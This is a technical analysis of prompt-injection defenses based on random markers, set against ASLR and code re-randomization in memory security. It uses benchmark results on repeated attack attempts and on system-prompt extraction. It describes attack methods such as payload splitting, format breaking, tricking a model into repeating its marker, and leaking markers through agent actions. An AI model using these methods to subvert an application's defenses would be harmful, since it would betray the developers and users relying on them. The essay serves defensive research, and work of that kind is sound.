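Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit processors to stop brute-force guessing. They argued that these machines would have at least 40 address bits available for randomization, and that nobody could make enough guesses to search them all unnoticed. They added that programs running in 32-bit mode on 64-bit processors would be no safer than before.

Operating systems have not always used all the random bits available. Linux on 64-bit x86 processors gives shared libraries 28 random bits by default. *The Illusion of Randomness* (Binosi et al., 2024) sampled memory layouts on Linux, Windows and macOS and found that the entropy of Linux libraries had dropped after kernel version 5.18. To improve performance, the kernel had begun to place large libraries at multiples of 2 MB instead of 4 KB, which fixes nine more bits of the address and leaves 19 random.

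At the pace of the 2004 attack, searching through 28 bits takes ten days on average, and searching through 19 bits takes half an hour. So a performance change returned some 64-bit systems to roughly the level of protection that Shacham and colleagues had defeated, although nobody had set out to weaken ASLR. Measuring entropy is therefore more reliable than assuming a system has the entropy its design should provide. The same applies to markers, and a developer can collect a few thousand from the running system and check how they vary.

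### Which markers an attacker could guess

The table compares the markers with the memory offsets. It assumes that the attacker gets one guess per request and must guess the whole secret at once. The faster rate matches the attack on Apache, and the slower rate is just below an alarm threshold of ten.

| Secret | Bits | Average number of guesses | Time at 150 guesses a second | Time at nine guesses a minute |
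|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 84 separators, new choice for each request | 6.4 | 84 | Under a second | 9 minutes |
| PaX library offset, fixed | 16 | 32,768 | 216 seconds | 2.5 days |
| Linux library offset with 2 MB alignment, fixed | 19 | 262,144 | 29 minutes | 20 days |
| Linux library offset by default, fixed | 28 | 134 million | 10 days | 28 years |
| Six-character nonce from 36 symbols, new for each request | 31 | 2.2 billion | 166 days | 460 years |
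| 24-digit hexadecimal marker, new for each request | 96 | $8 \times 10^{28}$ | $10^{19}$ years | $10^{22}$ years |

Only the separator drawn from a list of 84 is easy to guess. An attacker who has the list has an even chance of matching the separator within 58 attempts. Even an outsider could plant that many comments or emails, though each has no effect until an agent reads it.

Guessing the six-character nonce is impractical. An agent takes far longer to answer than Apache took to crash, and each answer costs money. One three-week public competition on prompt injection attracted about 272,000 attempts. That many random guesses would have a one in 8,000 chance of hitting the nonce even once. The chance depends on the alphabet, however. Six hexadecimal digits have only 24 bits, so the same number of guesses would succeed with a probability of 1.6%.

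The 96-bit marker is far longer than it needs to be to resist guessing alone. A defender who expects at most a million guesses and wants the chance of a match to stay below one in a thousand needs a billion possible values, or 30 bits. A marker longer than that adds little protection, because the defense is then limited by the rate at which attacks succeed despite a wrong guess.

A marker can also be long without having much entropy. In Dorzhiev and Liu's design, only the random bytes that go into the hash justify the figure of 96 bits. A marker hashed from the time alone would be just as long, but an attacker who knew the time of the request to within a second would have at most a billion nanosecond values to try, or about 30 bits, and could test them all against a leaked marker on their own computer.

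### Repeated attempts that guess nothing

An attacker who ignores the marker can still gain by trying again, because a model's output varies from run to run and the attacker can reword the text. How much repetition helps depends on whether the failures are independent.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with one attempt 4.7% of the time, with ten attempts 33.6% and with a hundred 63.0%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures but attributes them to coding tests with Gray Swan's automated attacker.

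If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.953^{10} = 38\%$ in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The 38% is close to the measured rate, but the 99% is far above it.

The likeliest explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose there are $m$ scenarios and an attempt on scenario $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. Then the average chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

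$$P_k = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)^k$$

When the $p_i$ differ and the attacker gets more than one attempt, this is always lower than the result for a single average rate. The attacker succeeds early in the easy scenarios, where later attempts add nothing, and keeps failing in the hard ones.

A simple mixture reproduces the figures for Opus 4.5. If 37% of scenarios never break and each attempt on the other 63% succeeds 7.5% of the time, the chance of a breach is 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Many other mixtures would fit these three numbers about as well, and attempts may also fail together because one attacker's ideas resemble each other. But the fit casts doubt on Narisetty and colleagues' interpretation of the data as a failure probability that "climbs toward certainty under repetition". The chance of a breach may instead level off until somebody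 finds a new kind of attack.

When an attacker has to guess a secret that the defender picked at random, no target is naturally harder than another, so the simple formula applies. An evaluator can therefore calculate the risk from guessing before testing, but has to measure the risk from other attacks.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI companies also provides data on repeated attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

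In each scenario, participants could insert text in one place, such as an email or a code comment, in a conversation already under way. They had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action, and in nearly all scenarios the agent's final reply also had to hide that action. Participants could see the conversation, and they could try an attack and read the agent's response before submitting the attack for judging.

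The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. However, an attack that caused harm but left a clue in the reply counted as a failure, so attackers who don't mind being discovered could succeed more often.

Participants broke all 37 scenarios of the main competition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 13 with Opus 4.5, in about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success in every scenario, participants would have broken about 30 of the 37. They chose which scenarios to attack, so some got fewer attempts than others, but the gap between 13 and 30 again suggests that scenarios differ greatly in difficulty.

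*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that the number of successful attacks on every model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of a plateau. This shows that further attempts kept producing successes, even on the strongest model, but not that every scenario would eventually be broken. The count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, since participants who found an attack that worked could vary it and use it there again. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

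A wrong guess at a memory address rules out only that address, whereas participants in the Arena learned which approaches worked. For several models, successes came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and reused it.

### Results for newer models

Gray Swan has repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026. It also made a benchmark from the first-quarter round, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic used the benchmark in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report released with the model in July 2026.

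| Model | Success with one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Within 15 if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Among other models, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. The Decoder reports 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says its newer Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model on this benchmark.

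These rates are much lower than Opus 4.5's on the earlier benchmark, although the two tests aren't directly comparable. The attacks on Opus 5 were also ready-made rather than adapted to it, and Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

The same system card therefore includes tests with attackers who refine their attacks. Shade, Gray Swan's automated system, was the attacker in the coding and computer-use tests. In the computer-use test, it trained directly on the test scenarios. In the coding test, it trained on the scenarios with earlier models and then attacked the new models. Professional red-teamers, who are hired to attack systems, wrote the attacks for the browser test. The table gives the results with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. The last column shows how many scenarios would be expected to break if all were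 equally difficult.

| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Expected if equally difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 126 |
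| Browser | Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

In the coding test, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker found a way into a third of the scenarios. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 200 attempts on that scenario succeeded, and all 2,600 attempts on the other 13 failed, so the average doesn't match the success rate in any scenario. For judging a particular agent, the share of scenarios that break within a stated number of attempts is usually more useful, because a determined attacker needs only one success.

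Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) makes the same distinction. In tests, one fixed attack had success rates of 3.1% and 3.6%, which fell to 0.3% and zero when the developer's prompt told the agent to ignore instructions in tool results. Gray Swan then used Shade to make up to 200 attempts per scenario in different agent software. Few individual attempts succeeded, but according to Reflection AI, a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. The fixed attack's low success rates gave little indication of how well the agent would resist repeated attempts.

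An attack's success also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

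Additional safeguards did more for Opus 5. When Anthropic added probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, the number of coding scenarios in which an attack succeeded fell from 13 to 4. In the browser test, the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls stopped every attack in all 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet, the true breach rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

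Later attempts may not be like earlier ones, and better attackers may come along. Willison (2026) makes this point about a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If another attempt were just like those, its chance of success would very probably be below 0.05%, but that estimate doesn't cover an attacker with a more sophisticated approach. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

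### Why limits on attempts protect secrets better

A developer can limit how often a user sends requests or how many outside texts an agent reads. These limits work well against guessing, because each guess has to go to the system that holds the secret, and practicing on another copy of the system doesn't help.

If an attack needs no secret, the attacker can test it thousands of times on their own copy of the agent before trying it on the victim's. The Arena results give some idea of how well attacks developed this way carry over. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks. On the more robust models, the Claude and GPT families, at least half worked again on the same model. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models in 44% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones, and none of those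 that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5.

An attacker who has found a working injection in private may need only one or two attempts on the real target. A limit of ten attempts a day would barely delay that attacker, although someone guessing a 31-bit nonce would need hundreds of thousands of years under the same limit.

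## How the secret leaks and what changing it prevents

A library address on 64-bit Linux has 28 random bits by default. Guessing it is slow enough that attackers look for a way to read an address instead. Under ordinary ASLR, one address is usually enough to locate the rest of the library, because the kernel shifts the whole library by a single offset.

Suppose an attacker's own copy of a library has one function at offset $o_1$ and a more useful one at offset $o_2$. If the victim's program reveals that the first function is at address $a$, the second must be at

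$$a - o_1 + o_2$$

This calculation does not depend on the number of random bits, so a leak defeats a 64-bit layout as easily as a 32-bit one. Similarly, the length of a marker in a prompt no longer matters once an attacker has read it, but how soon the defender replaces the marker can still matter.

### Leaks through ordinary bugs

Some early leaks came from format string bugs, in which a program uses an attacker's input as the template for its own output and may print parts of its memory. These bugs had become rare by 2008. *Breaking the memory secrecy assumption* (Strackx, Younan and colleagues, 2009) counts 24 of them among the 5,634 vulnerabilities reported in 2008, compared with 563 buffer overflows. But the paper also shows that a different and very ordinary mistake can leak just as much.

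The example is a small server that asks for a username and a password. It copies the name into a 100-byte buffer with a C function that stops at a maximum length, which programmers use to prevent overflows. But if the name fills the buffer, this function doesn't add the zero byte that marks the end of a string. When the server prints a greeting with the name, it keeps printing whatever comes next in memory, including the stack canary and two stack addresses. The attacker can then overflow the password buffer, write the correct canary back into place and point the return address at the right location. The exploit worked on an emulated ARM machine with ASLR and canaries switched on.

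Two safety measures made this leak possible. Programmers commonly use the length-limited copy function in place of an unsafe one, and the compiler placed buffers directly next to the canary so that an overflow could not reach other variables. Strackx and colleagues wrote the server themselves, but the logging program of FreeBSD 3.2 had contained the same copying mistake.

### Leaks that defeat finer randomization

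One response was to randomize more than the starting address. Researchers proposed shuffling the functions in a library, the blocks of code within each function, or even individual instructions, so that one leaked address would no longer reveal the locations of the rest of the code.

In *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (2013), Snow, Monrose and colleagues defeated an idealized defense that redid all of this each time a program started. Their attack needs one code address and a leak that works repeatedly. It reads the code at that address, follows its references to other parts of the program, and assembles an exploit from the fragments it finds. The whole process runs in a script inside the victim's browser, and Snow and colleagues demonstrated it with a real exploit for Internet Explorer. Finer shuffling didn't help because the attack learned the layout after the shuffling was over.

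Other defenses moved their most sensitive data, such as return addresses, to a region at a random location and removed every pointer to it. An attacker who can read any address still doesn't know which one to read, and trying addresses at random usually crashes the program. *Poking Holes in Information Hiding* (Oikonomopoulos, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2016) showed how to find such regions without accessing them. The attacker gets the program to request large blocks of memory and observes whether each request succeeds. A request fails if it is bigger than the largest free gap, so the largest request that succeeds gives the size of that gap, which ends where the hidden region begins.

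On 64-bit Linux, the region can start at any of about $2^{35}$ positions in the largest free area. Each answer halves the range of possible gap sizes, so about 34 answers are enough to measure the larger of the two gaps around the region. The remaining bit is whether the region is above or below that gap. Oikonomopoulos and colleagues could also find this bit with requests whose memory the program keeps. In many programs a failed request leads only to an error message, so the search causes few crashes or none.

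The operating system's kernel also has a random layout, and a wrong guess there typically crashes the whole machine. *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks Against Kernel Space ASLR* (2013) describes how an ordinary program can learn about the layout without guessing. The program shares hardware such as caches with the kernel, so it can put that hardware into a known state, time a memory access and infer where things are in memory. The attack doesn't need a bug that prints memory, so fixing all such bugs would not stop it.

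### Making a leaked address expire

Redrawing a secret adds at most one bit of security against guessing, but it can help far more against leaks. An exploit that uses a leaked address works every time if the layout stays the same, but only with probability $2^{-n}$ if the system redraws $n$ random bits before the attacker can use the address. For a 28-bit offset, that probability is about one in 268 million.

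Changing the layout prevents an attack only if the new layout takes effect after the leak and before the attacker uses what leaked. An early system for the Minix 3 operating system could re-randomize once a second. Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues (2015), in *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures*, point out that an attacker on a network can leak an address and exploit it within that second.

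TASR moves all of a program's code after each output and before the next input, rather than on a timer. It uses this timing because a remote attacker can learn something only when the program produces output, and can use it only when the program next accepts input. To move the code safely, TASR has to find and update every pointer to it, so programs must be recompiled with a modified compiler that records where these pointers are.

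Bigelow and colleagues tested TASR by running the published tool for Blind ROP, which learns a return address one byte at a time, against a vulnerable version of the Nginx web server. Every request triggered a new layout, so an address was useless by the time the tool had assembled it. The attack failed in the first of its six stages.

TASR slowed a set of standard benchmark programs, which mostly compute and rarely read or write, by 2.1% on average and 10.1% at worst. It changed the slowest program's layout only twice, so most of that program's overhead must have come from bookkeeping. A web server re-randomizes constantly and could slow down much more, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not measure this.

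TASR also leaves some leaks usable:

- Data stays where it is, because C programs often treat addresses of data as ordinary numbers and the system can't tell which numbers to update. An attacker who has learned where the program stores a code pointer may be able to make the program use that pointer, without knowing the address in it.
- Moving the code as a block doesn't change the distances within it, so an attacker can still overwrite part of an address to reach something nearby.
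- A script in a browser can leak an address and use it inside the same process. No output or input occurs in between, so nothing triggers a new layout.

*Shuffler* (Williams-King, Gobieski and colleagues, 2016) returned to moving code on a timer, but with a much shorter interval: it moves a program's functions every 20 to 50 milliseconds. Function pointers hold positions in a hidden table, so Shuffler has to update only the table when functions move. It also encrypts return addresses on the stack. A background thread prepares the next copy of the code while the program runs. With a 20-millisecond interval, the program pauses for only 0.06 milliseconds each time.

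Shuffler slowed the benchmark programs by 14.9% when it moved their code every 50 milliseconds. Published attacks of the kind that Snow and colleagues developed took between 2.3 and 378 seconds, so the code would have moved dozens of times before the fastest one finished. Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, estimate that a system has to re-randomize at least every 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the program, to stay ahead of such attacks. Shuffler re-randomizes far more often than that, but its margin depends on attacks not getting much faster.

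The protection also has practical drawbacks. Shuffler breaks C++ exceptions and the loading of libraries while a program runs, and if a shuffle takes too long, the program doesn't wait for it to finish. Jelesnianski et al. (2022) criticize systems of this type for relying on background threads or approximate time limits and for not being designed to scale. Williams-King and colleagues ran Nginx with up to 24 worker processes, but each process needs its own shuffling thread.

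### The study of per-request separators

An attacker usually needs a second bug or a measurement to read a memory address, but a marker in a prompt is part of the model's input, and the model may repeat it. Dorzhiev and Liu measured how often this happens, comparing separators from the published pool of 84 with new ones generated for each request.

The tests used 16 fixed inputs, one of them a harmless request for a summary, on Llama 3.3 70B. Two newer attacks ran 100 times with each kind of separator, and the other inputs ran 30 times. The table gives the six most informative results.

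| Input | Runs per condition | Attack succeeded, pool | Attack succeeded, new separator | Separator leaked, pool | Separator leaked, new separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling and urgency | 100 | 88% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Context manipulation | 100 | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Payload splitting | 30 | 86.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Several methods combined | 30 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
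| Format breaking | 30 | 0% | 0% | 46.7% | 0% |
| Request to repeat the marker | 30 | 6.7% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

None of the other ten inputs caused a leak. Their success rates were at most 13.3% with the pool and 6.7% with new separators.

The paper gives the 95% confidence interval for 30 runs as ±9 percentage points at a rate of 50%, but that is the standard error. The paper's own formula, the Wilson interval, gives about ±17 points. With that formula, the leak rate of 46.7% could be from 30% to 64%, and the leak rate of zero could be as high as 11%. These ranges don't overlap, so the fall in leakage is probably real, and so is the fall for payload splitting. The drop from 40% to 20% for the combined attack could be chance, as Dorzhiev and Liu caution.

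When an input contained a direct request for the marker, the model repeated it every time in both conditions. Making a marker unpredictable does not make the model keep it confidential. Dorzhiev and Liu conclude that preventing this leak requires a filter that checks each response for strings shaped like separators.

The format-breaking input contains imitation markers meant to get the model to repeat the real ones. The paper attributes the drop to zero to the new separators matching none of these imitations. But the input was the same in every run while the defense chose among 84 separators, so exact matches could hardly account for leaks in nearly half the runs. The new separators also look different, and the model may have been less likely to copy a string of hexadecimal digits into an answer.

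The separators' new appearance, rather than their secrecy, may also explain why the attack with altered spelling succeeded less often, since no separator leaked in those runs. The attack's success rate did not change significantly on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Dorzhiev and Liu suggest that new separators help more when a model is already more vulnerable. Alternatively, Llama may have followed the new separators more reliably than the old ones, while DeepSeek responded to both in much the same way.

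A third condition, in which the defense used the same new-style separator for every request, would separate the two explanations. If attacks that don't contain the separator still succeeded about 38% of the time on Llama, the improvement would come from the separator's form. The increase in that rate when the attacker was given the separator would measure the value of secrecy.

The study also did not test the attack that motivated it, in which someone obtains a separator from one response and uses it in a later request. A leak should make little difference for the published pool, because the list is already public and the defense picks from it at random for each request. Seeing one separator doesn't help an attacker predict the next, so the attacker matches it once in 84 requests on average, with or without a leak. Leaks are far more serious for an application that uses the same random string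 for every request, because the attacker then has the right string until the developer changes it.

Generating new separators at least adds little time. The paper reports an extra 2.7 microseconds per request, although the averages it gives, 1.4 and 4.1 milliseconds, differ by 2.7 milliseconds. Either is negligible next to a model's response time, which typically exceeds half a second. On 100 harmless requests, a model acting as judge rated the answers an average of 5.00 out of 5 with new separators, 4.98 with the pool and 4.96 with no defense.

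### How well models keep secrets in a prompt

A developer could tell the model not to reveal the marker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this kind of instruction protects other secrets. The researchers put an authentication token, a database identifier and an escalation code into a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. In each round, the attacker made ten attempts, kept the most successful ones, varied them and tried new approaches. Both attacker and defender ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

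The nine configurations included an undefended baseline. A score of 0.9 or more out of 1 normally meant that a single response had revealed all three secrets.

| Defense | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Filtering of inputs | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Fixed tags around the user's input | 84 |
| Instructions that rank the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 |
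| All defenses combined except output filtering | Not reached in 500 |
| Output filtering, alone or with all the others | Not reached in 500 |

After 25 rounds, none of the defended configurations had reached 0.9. The scores then stayed low for a long time before jumping in a single round, so a short test would have been misleading. The attacks in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) also became much less effective when the developer added an instruction to refuse such requests, but they were not designed to get around a defense. Deep and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who adapts would have recovered at least some of that effectiveness.

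Only output filtering kept the score at zero. Ordinary program code compared each response with the system prompt and blocked it if it contained part of that text. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000. The zero is partly a result of the scoring method, because the scoring program also looked for exact copies of the secrets. A secret the model had encoded or spelled out one letter at a time would have passed the filter and counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

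The combination of defenses without an output filter did better than the abstract suggests when it says that every defense relying on the model eventually broke. Of 5,000 attacks on this combination, 23 revealed something, and the highest score was 0.10. Revealing one whole secret would have scored 0.30, so none of the three secrets leaked in full. Stacked defenses can evidently hold for thousands of attempts, at least against this attacker.

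A further test used models with their normal safety settings on and no added defense. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had revealed all three in one response by round 300.

Output filtering works well for random markers. The application can search for the exact marker, and no legitimate answer should contain it, so the filter will rarely block anything useful. In an agent, the filter also has to check tool calls, since a marker can leak through an outgoing email or a web address. The filter would still miss an encoded marker.

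### How many replies it takes to leak a marker

A secret can also leak a little at a time. Deep and colleagues saw their attacker learn from changes in the model's refusals, even though the model never printed the secret. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) uses information theory to show that if a secret holds $H$ bits and each reply reveals at most $\ell$ bits on average, the attacker needs at least $H/\ell$ replies to learn all of it.

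Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a version that allows for errors. Suppose the secret is one of $K$ equally likely strings, each reply reveals $I$ bits, and the attacker accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of getting the string wrong. After $N$ replies the attacker has at most $NI$ bits of information. A standard result called Fano's inequality says that the chance of error is then at least

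$$1 - \frac{NI + 1}{\log_2 K}$$

Setting this to at most $\varepsilon$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

The paper's better-known formula, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$, leaves out the length of the secret and doesn't hold in general. If the secret is a single yes-or-no fact and one reply reveals it, one query is enough for any $\varepsilon$, but the formula gives about ten for $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$.

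The next table applies the longer formula to secrets that stay fixed, with a 10% chance of error.

| Fixed secret | Average number of guesses | Minimum replies at 1 bit each | Minimum replies at 0.01 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit library offset | 32,768 | 14 | 1,340 |
| 31-bit nonce | 1.1 billion | 27 | 2,690 |
| 96-bit marker | $4 \times 10^{28}$ | 86 | 8,540 |

Lengthening a marker from 31 to 96 bits makes it infeasible to guess, but an attacker needs only about three times as many replies that leak information about it. Similarly, in the search for hidden memory regions, about 34 yes-or-no answers replaced billions of guesses.

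Kaneko and Baldwin also measured real attacks on seven models, including attempts to extract system prompts. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they saw the probabilities of the output tokens, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. An application that shows users the model's reasoning may therefore reveal its marker sooner. These counts don't carry over directly to markers, because an extraction counted as successful if the text was at least 80% similar to the original, and a forged marker may need every character right.

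*Spore* (2026) reports an attack on GPT-5.4 that extracted private information at more than 1 bit per query, approaching 1.5. At 1.5 bits, the minimum for a fixed 31-bit nonce would be 18 replies. This comparison is rough because *Spore* uses the shorter formula to infer the rate from how fast errors fall.

All these calculations assume that the secret stays the same, so the attacker can combine what different replies reveal. Using a new marker for each request prevents this. If the attacker learns the answer to one yes-or-no question about a marker before guessing it, the chance of guessing correctly at most doubles, and the answer is useless once the next request begins. Monitoring is less developed. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) finds that most defenses against prompt leakage examine inputs, outputs or the protected text one at a time, and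 few look for an extraction spread over many requests.

### When a leak remains useful within one agent run

In an agent, "per request" can mean that the application draws a new marker for each call to the model, as Hines and colleagues recommend for datamarking, or that it draws one marker for the whole task. A long task can involve dozens of calls, and the agent may read outside text before many of them.

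If the marker lasts for the whole task, an outside attacker can use a leak when three conditions hold:

- Something the agent reads early on leads it to put the marker where the attacker can see it, such as a message, a public comment or a request to a website.
- The agent later reads text that the attacker can still change.
- The application is still using the same marker at that point.

The attacker may not need to see the marker. If the agent copies it into a file or a note and reads that text later, the marker comes back inside material that should not contain it. This resembles the browser script that TASR can't stop, where the leak and its use both happen inside one process. The attack is easier for a user who chats with the agent directly, because a marker that lasts for a whole conversation can leak in one reply and the user can include it in the next message.

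TASR's rule applies fairly well to agents. The application should draw a new marker after any action whose effects an outsider could see and before the agent next reads outside text. The simplest way to guarantee this is to draw a new marker for every tool result. A timer like Shuffler's would fit poorly because an agent's steps vary so much in duration.

Expiry is less certain in a prompt. After TASR moves the code, a stale address no longer leads to the code the attacker wanted, whatever the program does. But an old marker may still be in the conversation, next to text the model treated as valid earlier, and whether it is treated as expired depends only on the model. The application can reduce this risk by rewriting earlier tool results with the new marker before each call. Changing text the model has already processed prevents the provider from reusing its cached work, so the call costs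 more. Identifiers of buttons and links are easier to expire, because program code can delete the old ones from its table.

How much damage a leak does depends on the defense. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, knowing the right nonce helped attackers greatly on web pages and hardly at all on JSON fields. A developer who uses random page identifiers should therefore replace them each time the agent rereads the page. For the JSON defense, replacing the nonce would have added almost no protection in that test.

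## Attacks that work without knowing the secret

TASR makes a leaked address useless before the attacker can exploit it, and generating a new marker for every tool result could do much the same in a prompt. Neither defense helps against an attack that doesn't need the secret. Evans and colleagues sort attacks on randomized defenses into five classes and ask how much changing the secret while the system runs helps against each.

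### Five classes of attack

The last column of the table adds the nearest equivalent in a prompt.

| Class | What the attacker does | What changing the secret adds | Nearest equivalent in a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Exploits something that the randomization doesn't affect | Nothing | An injection that ignores the marker |
| Deputy | Gets the program to apply the secret on the attacker's behalf | Nothing | An injection that gets the model to supply the secret |
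| Brute force and entropy reduction | Guesses, sometimes with an attack that works for many values at once | At most doubles the expected time | A forged separator from a known list, or a near miss |
| Probing | Learns the secret from the system's behavior, then attacks | Can stop the attack if the secret changes very fast | A marker that leaks in a reply |
| Incremental | Learns the secret piece by piece | Possibly a great deal | Many replies that each reveal a little |

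Evans and colleagues see the most promise in the last class, but only if the secret changes often. Their example is the four-byte key. If it never changes, an attacker can find it one byte at a time in at most 1,024 guesses. Under their model, an attacker needs about 250,000 guesses for a 90% chance of success if the key changes after every 100 guesses, and about 40 billion if it changes after every four. At the speed of the attack on Apache, those guesses would take half an hour and eight years, respectively. They consider the slower schedule ineffective and the faster one too demanding for most servers.

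Against circumvention and deputy attacks, no schedule helps. The reason follows from the way Evans and colleagues describe entropy reduction. Let $K$ be the set of all possible secrets and $W$ the set of secrets for which one particular attack works. If the defender picks the secret uniformly at random, a single attempt succeeds with probability

$$\frac{|W|}{|K|}$$

An attack that needs an exact guess has $|W| = 1$. Attackers can enlarge $W$ by putting filler instructions in front of their code, so that a jump to any of the fillers also leads to the code. With 127 one-byte fillers, up to 128 addresses work, which removes as much as 7 bits of entropy. Some browser exploits filled so much memory with copies of the attacker's code that they often succeeded on the first attempt.

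In a circumvention attack, $W$ is the whole of $K$, so the number of bits doesn't affect the chance of success. For prompts, this is the case $q = p$ in the formula for separators, where a right guess is no more likely to succeed than a wrong one. Such an injection may still fail because a model's output varies, but having more possible markers doesn't change its chance of success.

### Memory attacks that never learned an address

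The simplest way to attack without knowing a secret address is to use memory that the operating system doesn't move. Ubuntu's developers randomized the main program only for software they considered critical for security, because programs that can run at any address were slower on 32-bit processors and they weren't sure that all software would still work. An attacker who found enough useful code in an unrandomized program could ignore the libraries. Evans and colleagues also cite an Adobe Reader exploit that got around ASLR on Windows Vista and Windows 7 by chaining fragments of existing code.

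An agent has the same kind of gap if the application marks web pages and emails but not file names or stored notes. Someone who can choose a file name then avoids the defense. An evaluator can look for such gaps by listing every way outside text reaches the prompt.

**Partial overwrites** change only the end of an address already in memory. ASLR doesn't randomize the last 12 bits, so if an attacker replaces just the last byte, the random part stays correct and the processor goes to another location in the same 256-byte block. Evans and colleagues liken this to a deputy attack, because the attacker uses data already in the program instead of learning the secret. But the attacker can reach only nearby locations, and many programs have nothing useful there.

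**Data-only attacks** change the values a program works with but leave its code and order of execution alone. Suppose a record in memory contains a buffer followed by a field that the program relies on. An overflow from the buffer can change that field, and the attacker needs to know only the distance between the two. Standard ASLR moves them together, so that distance stays the same. Some proposed systems also rearrange the contents of records, but doing this safely requires a detailed analysis of each program. The fake transaction in the tests by Choi and colleagues worked similarly, changing the total but not the agent's procedure.

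**Address-oblivious code reuse** targets systems that hide code addresses even from attackers who can read memory. Such a system must still keep references to its functions in some form so the program can call them. An attacker who works out what a reference does can make the program use it at the wrong moment without learning the address behind it. The term appears in the title of a 2017 paper by Rudd and colleagues on leak-resistant defenses. Later re-randomization papers, such as *Making Code Re-randomization Practical with MARDU* (2019), cite that work. Moving the code more often doesn't stop the attack if the system keeps its own references valid after every move.

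Attackers can also use methods that don't depend on memory layout. An SQL injection, which inserts commands into a database query, works however the web server's memory is arranged.

Most of these memory attacks depend on a particular feature of the target, such as a trusted field next to a buffer or a useful function close to another one. Prompt injection depends much less on such features, because the model reads the attacker's text whether or not they are present.

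### Adaptive attacks on published defenses

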